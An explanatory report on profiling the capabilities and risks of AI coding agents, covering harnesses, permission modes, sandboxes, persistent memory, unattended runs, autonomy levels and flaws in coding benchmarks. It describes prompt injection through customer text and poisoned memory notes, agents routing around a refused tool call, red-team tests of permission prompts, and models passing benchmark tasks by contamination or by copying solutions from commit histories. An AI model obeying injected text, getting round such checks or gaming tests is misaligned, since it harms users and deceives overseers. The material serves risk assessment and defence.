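# Capability profiles of AI coding agents and their use in risk classification

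## What a coding agent is and what its capability profile records

An AI coding agent is a program that carries out software work in several steps, mostly on its own. It reads code, changes it, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next step. It consists of a large language model and a harness. The model is trained on large amounts of text and code and produces text in reply to text. The harness is everything else in the agent, the software that passes the model its instructions, carries out the operations it requests, stores its notes and enforces limits on it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, uses the formula "agent = model + harness". Some papers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing as "harness". Widely used coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google.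 "Coding assistant" is a broader term that also includes tools that only suggest code for a person to accept.

A capability profile records what one coding agent can do in one deployment, on which files and systems, and with whose permission. It is specific to a deployment because the same product can be nearly harmless in one company and dangerous in another, depending on what the company connects it to. Somebody makes the profile by filling in a capability inventory, a checklist of things a coding agent might be able to do. Organisations then use the profile to assign the agent to a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, which decides which safeguards it needs.

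### The agent loop

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder that also holds the history of every change. They type commands into a shell, a program that runs them. One such command runs the project's tests, small programs that each check whether the code gives the right answer in a particular case.

A language model produces only text, so it can do none of this by itself. The harness supplies tools, which are operations the model may call, such as reading a file or running a shell command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the details it needs, such as the shell tool and a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness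 runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic gives a worked example in its documentation for developers. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the name of a file in the project, and the session runs like this:

1. The model requests the shell command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
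2. The model requests the contents of two files, auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. The harness returns both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model replies with text only: it has fixed the bug and the tests pass. There is no tool call in the reply, so the loop stops.

Nobody told the agent where the fault was or which files to open. Each request depended on the output before it, and a larger job can chain dozens of calls in the same way. The user can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. With a cap of two turns, this session would have ended before the edit. (A turn here is one pass through the loop. Bolin uses the word for the whole stretch from the user's message to the final reply, so turn counts from the two companies do not compare.)

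The model ordinarily ends the loop by its own judgement. According to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, a loop of this kind stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. In the auth.ts session, a test run supports that judgement, but there is much less to support it in a project without tests.

The harness controls whether a tool call requested by the model is carried out. If the harness refuses a call in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore blocks one call without ending the job. A "blocked" entry in a capability profile applies only to the route that was refused, and the agent may still be able to reach the same result by another route.

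### Three groups of capability

**Code generation** covers writing, completing, translating and explaining code. A model can do all of this without tools. The output has no effect until a person or a tool runs it.

**System interaction** covers the shell, files, git and cloud services. The shell matters most because an agent can reach so much else through it. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. Git keeps a repository's history. A commit saves a set of changes to that history, at first only on the developer's own machine. A push sends commits to the shared copy, which colleagues work from and automatic systems often use to build the live product. A cloud credential is a secret key to an account with a company that rents out servers and storage. An agent with the key can start machines and read or delete databases, if the key allows it. Users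 can also extend the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data, such as a bug tracker. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads to do a particular job.

**Autonomy with memory** covers how long the agent can work without a person and what it carries from one session to the next. The permission mode determines which actions run immediately, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. A sandbox enforces limits on the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach.

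OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, treats permission modes and sandboxes as separate controls that work together. Anthropic makes the same distinction. The mode determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. An agent that never asks for approval may therefore be unable to touch anything outside one folder, while one that asks every time may gain access to the whole machine if a user carelessly approves an action. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits. A profile's sandbox entry should name the tools that the sandbox covers, because a bare "yes" can hide the fact that other tools run outside it.

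Anthropic explains that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model can read while it works. Instruction files that people write carry over between sessions, as do notes that the model writes for itself from corrections and preferences. Only the notes are persistent memory in the strict sense, which is information that the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one. The harness loads both the files and the notes into the model's context when a conversation starts, but does not enforce them. A note such as "never push on a Friday" therefore makes a Friday push less likely but does not prevent it.

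These groups appeared roughly in that order. Code completion came first, from 2021, using models trained on code such as the original Codex (OpenAI later reused the name for its agent). Agents that work on a whole repository followed in 2024, among them SWE-agent, a research system that navigates the files, edits them and runs the tests. OpenAI released the Codex command-line agent in April 2025. Long unattended sessions became common over 2025 and 2026, and permission prompts were one obstacle to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that asking before every file write and command by default kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The new mode, released in March 2026 and available to all users by July, hands most of those decisions to a second model that reviews actions before they run. By July, Barbaste and colleagues had also found in Codex's source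 code a memory that the agent itself maintains across sessions.

### Function, competence and access

People use the word "capability" for at least three things. A function is a kind of work the product offers, such as code review or test writing. Competence is how reliably the agent completes a kind of task, as measured by tests. One such measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Access is the set of files, networks, accounts and credentials the agent can reach and change.

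An agent's competence at a task and its access to the systems involved vary independently. An agent that is very good at restructuring databases may be deployed where it has no database to change, while one that is bad at it may have access to a live database. The second case is more worrying, and neither a product brochure, which lists functions, nor a benchmark score, which measures competence, would reveal it. Access depends on the settings and accounts of the particular deployment, so somebody has to inspect them.

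This confusion between functions and capabilities appears in the governance literature. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) lists twenty "capabilities" of coding assistants as part of a scheme for sorting agents into risk tiers. The entries include code generation, code review, bug detection, documentation, translation between programming languages and architecture recommendations. Nearly all are functions. "Version control integration" applies both to an agent that only reads a repository's history and to one that pushes to the shared copy. "Infrastructure as code" means that the assistant writes templates for setting up servers, but the list doesn't specify whether it can also apply them to a running system. There are no entries for running shell commands, holding credentials or remembering things between sessions. Liu and colleagues do cover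 production access, memory and the agent's reach elsewhere in their scheme, and they intend the list as background for the user who scores those. The list is an adequate description of what buyers get but a poor guide to an agent's risks.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, define a capability as an action that a system can execute autonomously with the tools and resources it has access to, such as running code, searching the internet or modifying documents. They distinguish capabilities from affordances, a term they take from the design researcher William Gaver for the properties of an environment that make actions possible. They count the model, its tools, its instructions, its memory and its access controls as affordances. For example, a file-editing tool and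 write permission are affordances that give a system the capability to change a file.

Their main argument for this is that tools are the wrong thing to count. Several search products enable the same action, while a single MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub enables many, from reading proposed changes to committing new ones. Tool counts are even more misleading for coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code and one in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about a hundred lines. But that one tool is a shell, so a tool count would rank an agent that can run almost any command at the bottom.

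The definition does not fully fit coding agents. Read literally, it would leave shell commands off the profile of an agent that has to ask before each command, because that agent executes nothing autonomously. That seems wrong, since changing one setting would put them back. It is safer to record each action along with the permission it needs. The categories also overlap. Khoo and colleagues list running code under "operational" capabilities and pushing code to a remote repository under "interaction", but a coding agent with a shell usually pushes by running a command. Anyone who ticks the first and not the second therefore has to check that something prevents the push. The "cognitive" group, which includes planning and choosing the right tool, is closer to competence and varies by degree, so a yes-or-no entry gives little information about it.

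A workable entry in a capability profile includes an action, what it applies to, and whose approval it needs, as in "Pushes to any branch of the shared repository, no approval." "Uses git" is too vague because it leaves out which git actions the agent can take, on what, and with whose approval.

### One agent at a small online shop

A hypothetical shop has a few staff, one repository for its website, and a cloud account that runs the site and stores customers' orders. It uses one coding product with one underlying model and could set the product up in three ways.

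| | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Suggests code in the editor | Edits the repository and runs commands in a sandbox | Works unattended overnight |
| Files it can change | None; the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion | The developer's own copy of the repository | The repository, including the shared copy |
| Shell commands | None | Yes, after a person approves each one | Yes, with nobody there to ask |
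| Push to the shared repository | No | No | Yes |
| Cloud credentials | None | None | Production (the live site and its data) |
| Notes between sessions | None | None | Yes |

Suppose a test of the discount code fails. In set-up A, the developer opens the file, reads a suggestion, accepts it and runs the test herself. In B, the agent goes through the loop from the auth.ts example but waits for her approval before each command. In C, she leaves the request in the evening and finds the fix in the shared repository the next morning. B and C could match exactly the same items on the list by Liu and colleagues. Even competence differs slightly between set-ups with the same model, because in A the model cannot run the test to check whether its first suggestion was wrong.

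The larger difference is in the blast radius, which is how much damage can result if the agent fails or someone misuses it. A bad suggestion in A does nothing until a developer accepts it. In B, she can usually undo a bad edit. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for databases, deployments and other remote systems, which the agent in C can access with its credentials.

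People outside the shop can misuse the agent too. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. For example, a customer complaint might tell the agent to copy the order database to some address. If the agent reads that complaint in A, the worst result is a strange suggestion on the developer's screen. In B, the copying would need a command that she approves and a sandbox that lets the data out. In C, the agent has the database key and no one has to approve what it does. If the instruction ends up in the agent's notes, the agent will read it again the following night.

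Set-up C allows more than at least one product does by default. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model blocks production deployments by default, so the shop would have to loosen the settings to get all of C. Auto mode does allow pushes by default to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, including the main one, subject to a check on their content. Many web projects automatically publish whatever reaches the main branch. If the shop's project does this, a push to the main branch is also a release, and the profile should record that next to the push.

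## Memory, unattended work and permissions in code and documents

Set-up C at the online shop keeps notes between sessions and works at night with nobody to approve its commands. Both features come from the harness, so most of the evidence on them is in source code and vendor documentation. Those sources can show what a product can do and how it behaves by default, but not how a particular company has configured it.

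### Context and compaction

A long session eventually outgrows the context window. Most harnesses handle this by compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the session continues from the summary. Barbaste and colleagues found some version of compaction in seven of the eleven systems they studied. Gemini CLI, for example, compacts once the conversation fills half of the context window, and keeps the latest 30% of the conversation word for word.

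Compaction shortens one session and carries nothing into the next, so it isn't persistent memory, but it does affect control. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can type "don't push" and the reviewing model will block pushes, because it rereads the conversation before each check. Anthropic warns that this limit can disappear if compaction removes the user's message, and recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks the action in every mode. Overnight runs are long enough that compaction is likely, so a limit that must last the whole run should be in the settings.

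When Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, compacts its context, it closes the session and opens a linked successor. The old transcript stays in a database that the agent can later search by keyword. This should count as memory in a profile, even though nobody chose to save the transcript.

### How persistent memory is built

**Instruction files** are the simplest form, usually named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md and kept in the repository. Several products load this file at the start of a session and load others from subfolders when the agent opens something there. Anyone who can commit to the repository, including the unknown author of a project that a developer has just downloaded, can change these files. Hermes scans each file for typical prompt-injection wording and rejects the whole file if it finds any. Pi, a deliberately small harness, loads the files whatever they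 contain and, according to its documentation, can't protect against injection through them.

The agent may write to these files too. OpenHands, another open-source system, tells the model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md. Codex's default sandbox makes the project's .git, .agents and .codex folders read-only, but the list of protected paths in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* does not include AGENTS.md. A file that looks like the team's instructions may therefore contain a line the agent added, which a person will notice only by reading the changes.

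In April 2026 Gemini CLI had a special tool for saving **notes that the agent writes for itself**. By July Google had removed the tool, and the model now edits GEMINI.md or a private file for each project, MEMORY.md, with the same tools it uses for code. Someone who looked for a memory tool in the tool list would find none and leave memory off the profile. Whether a person sees a note before the agent saves it presumably depends on the permission mode, since the default mode asks before each tool call and AUTO_EDIT mode approves edits automatically.

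Hermes keeps its notes in two files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters. It reads them only when a session starts, so a new note is saved to disk immediately but has no effect until the next session. The size limits restrict how much can accumulate, but they offer less protection against poisoned memory because a harmful instruction can fit in one sentence.

**Cross-session pipelines** move the writing out of the working session altogether. In Codex it goes like this:

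1. Once a session has been idle for long enough, a background process has a model extract what seems worth keeping. The process redacts secrets and stores the results in a database.
2. A sub-agent merges those results into files in the user's home folder. It has no network access and asks for no approvals, and it works from a comparison with the previous version of the files.
3. The harness adds memories to new sessions, ranked partly by how much earlier sessions used them.

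No person approves any of this. Users can open the files, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises against relying on hand edits to control them. Users can instead exclude a single session or every session that used web search or MCP tools, which are the most likely to contain text written by strangers. A related feature, OpenAI's *Chronicle*, generates memories from captures of the user's screen.

Barbaste and colleagues call this the most autonomous memory design in their sample. But as of May 2026, OpenAI shipped it switched off, and at launch did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Many installations may therefore lack a capability that appears in the source code, so the profile needs to record the actual setting. Gemini CLI also has a sub-agent that reads finished sessions, but it puts its proposals in an inbox and the user decides which to apply, a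 step that none of the other ten systems has.

**Skills written by the agent** can include scripts for the model to run, unlike notes. After a task, a background agent in Hermes reviews the work and may write a new skill or revise an old one. In later sessions, the model sees an index of skills and opens the full text of any that look relevant. Hermes scans skills for suspicious content when it installs them, which is a defence against malicious skills but not against incorrect ones.

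| | Who can write it | When the model reads it | Does a person see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Anyone who can change the repository, sometimes the agent | At the start, or on opening a nearby file | Only if someone reviews the change |
| Notes in Gemini CLI | The agent and the user | At the start | Depends on the permission mode |
| Codex pipeline | A background model and a sub-agent | In new sessions | No, but the user can inspect it later |
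| Skills in Hermes | A background agent, or the user | Index at the start, full text when needed | No required review |

Readers can see where a bad note could come from if the memory entry is specific, such as "a background agent saves notes from all sessions except those with web search, and nobody reviews them". The entry "Has memory: yes" would be true of every row, so it would not distinguish between them.

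### What lets an agent run unattended

If the model doesn't end the loop, a hard limit may, and these limits vary widely. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default and Hermes after 90. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has no limit unless the user sets one, and Pi has none.

An agent can also get stuck repeating itself. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode prompts the user for approval after three, but automatically rejects all such requests when it runs without a user. Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check of this kind in Claude Code or Codex, so a cap on turns or spending matters more when those agents run unattended.

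Hermes and OpenHands also guard against the agent stopping too early. If the agent in Hermes has changed code and not tested it since, the harness rejects the final answer and sends the model back to work. OpenHands can have a second model read the transcript after each run and either end the job or send a follow-up prompt, but that model can base its decision only on the transcript.

Retries let a long job continue after temporary errors. Pi recognises about forty kinds of temporary error and tries again. OpenCode waits longer after each failure before retrying. It also stores pending work in the saved conversation, so it can resume after a crash.

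#### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job. It usually has its own context window and returns a summary. Nine of the eleven systems support sub-agents, though Pi does so only through an extension. For a profile, the important thing is what the sub-agent may do:

- In Hermes it gets no tool that the parent lacks. It cannot write to memory, and by default it cannot start sub-agents of its own.
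- In Codex it inherits the parent's sandbox and command rules. Codex can also start one sub-agent for every row of a spreadsheet file, so a single request can become a large number of agents.
- In OpenCode it inherits the parent's prohibitions and its rules about folders outside the project. A rule that makes the parent ask first doesn't carry over in general, so the sub-agent's own settings have to be checked too.
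- In Claude Code a background sub-agent cannot show a prompt, so the harness denies whatever would have needed one. In auto mode the reviewing model also checks the task before the sub-agent starts, its actions along the way and its final report. Anthropic notes that a report which fails the check still reaches the parent, with a warning attached.

#### Scheduled and cloud-hosted sessions

Vendors now offer sessions that start without a user present. The documentation index for OpenAI's *Codex* lists "Automations" for recurring tasks, and Claude Code can run scheduled tasks in the cloud. Where a session runs affects what it can access. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. An agent in that environment may hold fewer credentials than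 one on a developer's laptop.

When nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, the harness has to refuse the action, pass the decision to another model or allow everything. Non-interactive runs of Claude Code, started with "claude -p", refuse the action. From version 2.1.302, they start in Manual mode, and any call that needs approval fails unless someone has approved it beforehand in the settings or connected another way to answer. Manual mode therefore greatly restricts what an unattended agent can do, rather than only slowing it down.

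People can review an agent's overnight work before accepting it, unlike in set-up C, where nobody reviews a change before the push. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a customer, the self-driving company Nuro, that runs research agents overnight in auto mode. In the morning, people review the finished pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to accept them.

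### Permission designs compared

**Approval for each action** lets a person reject any action, in principle. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment made for the study. Once per session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. By subtraction, 110 got past both. The testers' rejection rate fell to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

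Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than a developer guarding her own customers' orders. The study also doesn't report how often either reviewer blocked something harmless, which is the main drawback of a strict reviewer. But the gap is very large, and given the decline over a session, the number of prompts seems to be part of the problem. In set-up B, I expect the sandbox to protect more than the approvals do.

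**Rule-based policies** control commands by matching them against patterns. In Codex, a rule determines whether commands with a given prefix run immediately, need approval or never run. The rule's author can include examples that must and must not match, and Codex tests them when it loads the file. OpenCode parses each command, so "always allow" can cover every git commit without covering every git command. Hermes blocks commands that match any of twelve patterns for catastrophic actions, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off.

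Permission rules are predictable, but a broad one can allow almost any action. A rule that allows any Python command also allows the agent to delete files and open network connections, because a Python script can do both. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while auto mode is on.

**A second model that reviews actions** can judge commands that no rule covers. Claude Code first applies the user's explicit rules, then allows reads and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model. By default, that model blocks many actions, including force pushes (which overwrite shared history), mass deletion in cloud storage and commands that print a live credential. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, it leaves out the results of tool calls so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. After three blocks in a row or twenty in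 total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it replaces the person only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary, and everything inside the sandbox runs without review. If Claude Code's reviewer wrongly passes a command, the command runs with the user's own access unless the user has switched on the sandbox. Codex's reviewer can make the same mistake only about commands that needed to leave the sandbox.

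Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so in this test the models account for nearly all of Claude's resistance. The Codex figures are better evidence that the permission design matters, although full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, and the test can't separate their effects. Both products used a browser connection built for the test, without the vendors' own browser safeguards.

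**Operating-system sandboxes** block writes outside the permitted folders and block network connections, without relying on anyone's judgement about a command. By default, Codex makes the .git folder read-only. A commit writes to that folder, so it should need approval even though an edit does not.

**Containers** give the agent a separate file system and often a separate network. They protect the rest of the machine, but not what the developer puts in the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything in it, including Codex's credentials. Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands in a container, unless the container shares a folder with the host machine.

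**Modes that skip approval** exist in most of these products. Claude Code's is called bypassPermissions, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive sessions start in it. A few actions still trigger a prompt or a denial in this mode. Codex's equivalent removes both the approvals and the sandbox. Pi has neither by default. According to its documentation, people would mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. That is a fair point, but it leaves all the work of securing the agent to whoever deploys it.

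The defaults below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, except those for the other three products and Claude Code's sandbox, which come from the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues.

| Product | Date | Default approval | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | Interactive: a second model reviews. Non-interactive: calls that need approval fail | Optional (July 2026) |
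| Codex, in a folder under version control | June 2026 | Edits and commands inside the project run; the user approves anything beyond it | On, with network access off |
| Gemini CLI | July 2026 | The user approves each tool call | Supported |
| OpenCode | July 2026 | Most actions inside the project run; it asks about outside folders and files of secrets | None |
| Pi | July 2026 | Everything runs | None built in |

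The dates matter because vendors change defaults. Claude Code started in Manual mode until August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began moving individual and team subscribers to auto mode. Version 2.1.283 later extended this change to every plan. A July profile with the entry "asks before each command" could be wrong by September for a developer who had changed nothing. An organisation can prevent this by fixing the settings centrally. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for its own staff by ruling out full-access mode, restricting the network and turning on Auto-review.

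### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such arrangements. It names each level after the role left to the user:

1. **Operator.** The user directs every action, and the agent acts on command.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan and do the work together, and the user can take over at any point.
3. **Consultant.** The agent takes the lead over long stretches and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
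4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs an approval. The user can set the conditions beforehand.
5. **Observer.** The agent plans and does everything. The user can read the logs and has an emergency off switch.

The level names are easy to confuse with those of other scales, so a profile that gives a level should name the scale. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues on which "consultant" is level 2 and describes the AI's role.

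Set-up A is at level 1. Set-up B fits level 2 best, because the developer is at her keyboard and can change the code whenever she likes, even though the agent does much of the planning. B resembles level 4 in that the developer approves things, but approvals at level 4 are occasional, and B needs one for every command. Set-up C is at level 5, because the agent never asks the developer anything, although she can read the log in the morning.

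One product can cover most of this range. Claude Code in Manual mode is close to set-up B. In auto mode at a terminal, it is nearer level 4 because it returns to the user after repeated blocks. In a non-interactive run of the same mode, there is no user to return to, so the agent continues without the blocked action, which puts it at level 5. Feng and colleagues place two coding agents, SWE-agent and Devin, at level 4. That placement can only describe a typical configuration, but a profile has to record the configuration in use.

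An agent's level is also a poor guide to its access. OpenAI documents a Codex setting for automated checks in which the agent can only read files and never asks for approval. That agent is at level 5, and so is a Codex agent that has full access to the machine and never asks for approval. Liu and colleagues, who use this scale in their risk framework, state that higher levels require more rigorous controls. If that were the only rule, an agent that can only read files would get the same controls as one that could delete the shop's database.

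### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, tried to document agents across the whole market. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept 30 that met their criteria for agency, impact and practicality at the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, in six categories: product overview, company and accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety and evaluation. They worked from public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

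The fields on autonomy and control cover the autonomy level, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. An agent had to reach level 2 on the five-level scale to qualify. Staufer and colleagues also describe an agent at this threshold as doing most tasks independently and relying on a person for critical decisions, which sounds more like level 3 or 4, so the minimum is not entirely clear.

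Developers disclosed much more about how their agents work than about how safe they are. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, most often in the categories on safety and on interaction with other systems. Of the 240 safety-related fields, 135 were empty. If both counts use the same definition, 56% of the safety fields were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. This is a serious gap for anyone profiling a coding agent, because a test of the model doesn't cover the harness and its permissions.

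The Index is of limited use for coding products. It excludes agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. It includes Claude Code because Claude Code can do general tasks through code, and classifies it as a chat application with tools. But the cutoff date was December 31, 2025, before auto mode existed, so the entry can't reflect how Claude Code now handles approvals.

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. This distinction is worth copying in capability profiles. In the profile of set-up B, "Cloud credentials: none" should mean that somebody has confirmed that there are none.

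## What benchmarks measure about coding agents

Source code and product documents can show that an agent can edit a file or run a command, but not how often it completes a task correctly. Developers and outside testers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Typically the tester puts the agent in a prepared copy of a computer system, gives it a task and lets it work alone. A program called a verifier then checks the state in which the agent left the system.

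A small company can't run hundreds of such tests itself, so the competence entries in its profile will mostly come from published scores, some of which are much less reliable than they look.

### Code generation

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report with the change a programmer made to fix it. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the agent never sees then check its code. The agent solves the task only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that already passed still do. It may use tools while it works, but the score depends only on the code.

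In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests require a detail that the problem description never mentions. For example, one set of tests checks for a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses any other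 name fails. In about a fifth, the tests check work that the description doesn't request. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were the hard ones. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still enough to make comparisons between the top models unreliable. If no model could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 81%.

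Some models also passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. The model's training data had included the problem or its answer, which is called contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

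*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, withdrew that recommendation in July, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of the whole set, puts the unsolvable share at 15–24%. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counts tasks with tests lax enough to pass an incomplete fix, which means broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

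Judging by OpenAI's own numbers, some of the 80.3% was probably undeserved. Lax tests were the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves about 25% where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least one in twenty that experienced engineers thought it had no fair way to pass. It may have guessed correctly from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

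Newer benchmarks try to avoid this by keeping their tasks private or by judging more than whether tests pass. FrontierCode 2.0, listed in the catalogue attached to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, has 132 private tasks and grades a change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as getting billing right or moving customers to a new system. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one very easy or very hard task can move a score by up to ten points.

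On SWE-bench CLI, which uses changes that span several files, the best result in the list that accompanies Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* is 16.6%. This is far below the earlier 80% scores because the tasks got harder and the answers harder to find, not because the models got worse. A profile that still includes "resolves 80% of software issues" reflects results on the old test.

### System interaction

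Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0, which had 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. Later versions go well beyond code, and an agent may have to produce a database snapshot, a trained model, a formal proof or a musical score.

The Terminal-Bench team works to prevent cheating. Before accepting a task for version 3.0, it ran an agent that tried to cheat on the task. After each attempt, the software moves the agent's results to a separate container and runs the verifier there, so the agent cannot tamper with the tests. Agents can use the internet but are told not to look up solutions. The *Leaderboard integrity update*, written for version 2.0, gives a score of zero to any attempt that uses a solution found online.

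Version 4.0 came out in August 2026 with 66 tasks, each limited to eight hours. In Snorkel AI's October table, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 leads at 64.8%, with a margin of about three points for variation between runs. By late November, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Given that margin, the order of these models may be due to chance.

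The version number affects a score far more than the choice among the leading models does. These are results for the same models in the same products on successive versions, from the Terminal-Bench team and Snorkel AI:

| | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |

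Terminal-Bench added harder tasks in version 3.0. For version 4.0, it removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and recalibrated the time and computing power allowed, until the leading models rarely ran out of time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged. Benchmarks of this kind therefore seem better at ranking agents than at measuring how reliable any one of them is. That would make them more useful to a buyer choosing between products than to someone filling in a risk profile, who needs to know how reliable an agent is.

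#### Full and partial scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on desktop computer work that involves several applications at once. Yuan and colleagues report that an agent needs more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours.

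Tasks this long rarely end in plain success or failure, so the benchmark gives each a score *s* between 0 and 1 and summarises the results in two ways. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through exploration, sets out the formulas for *N* tasks:

- Partial = 100 × (the sum of all the scores *s*) / *N*
- Binary = 100 × (the number of tasks where *s* is exactly 1) / *N*

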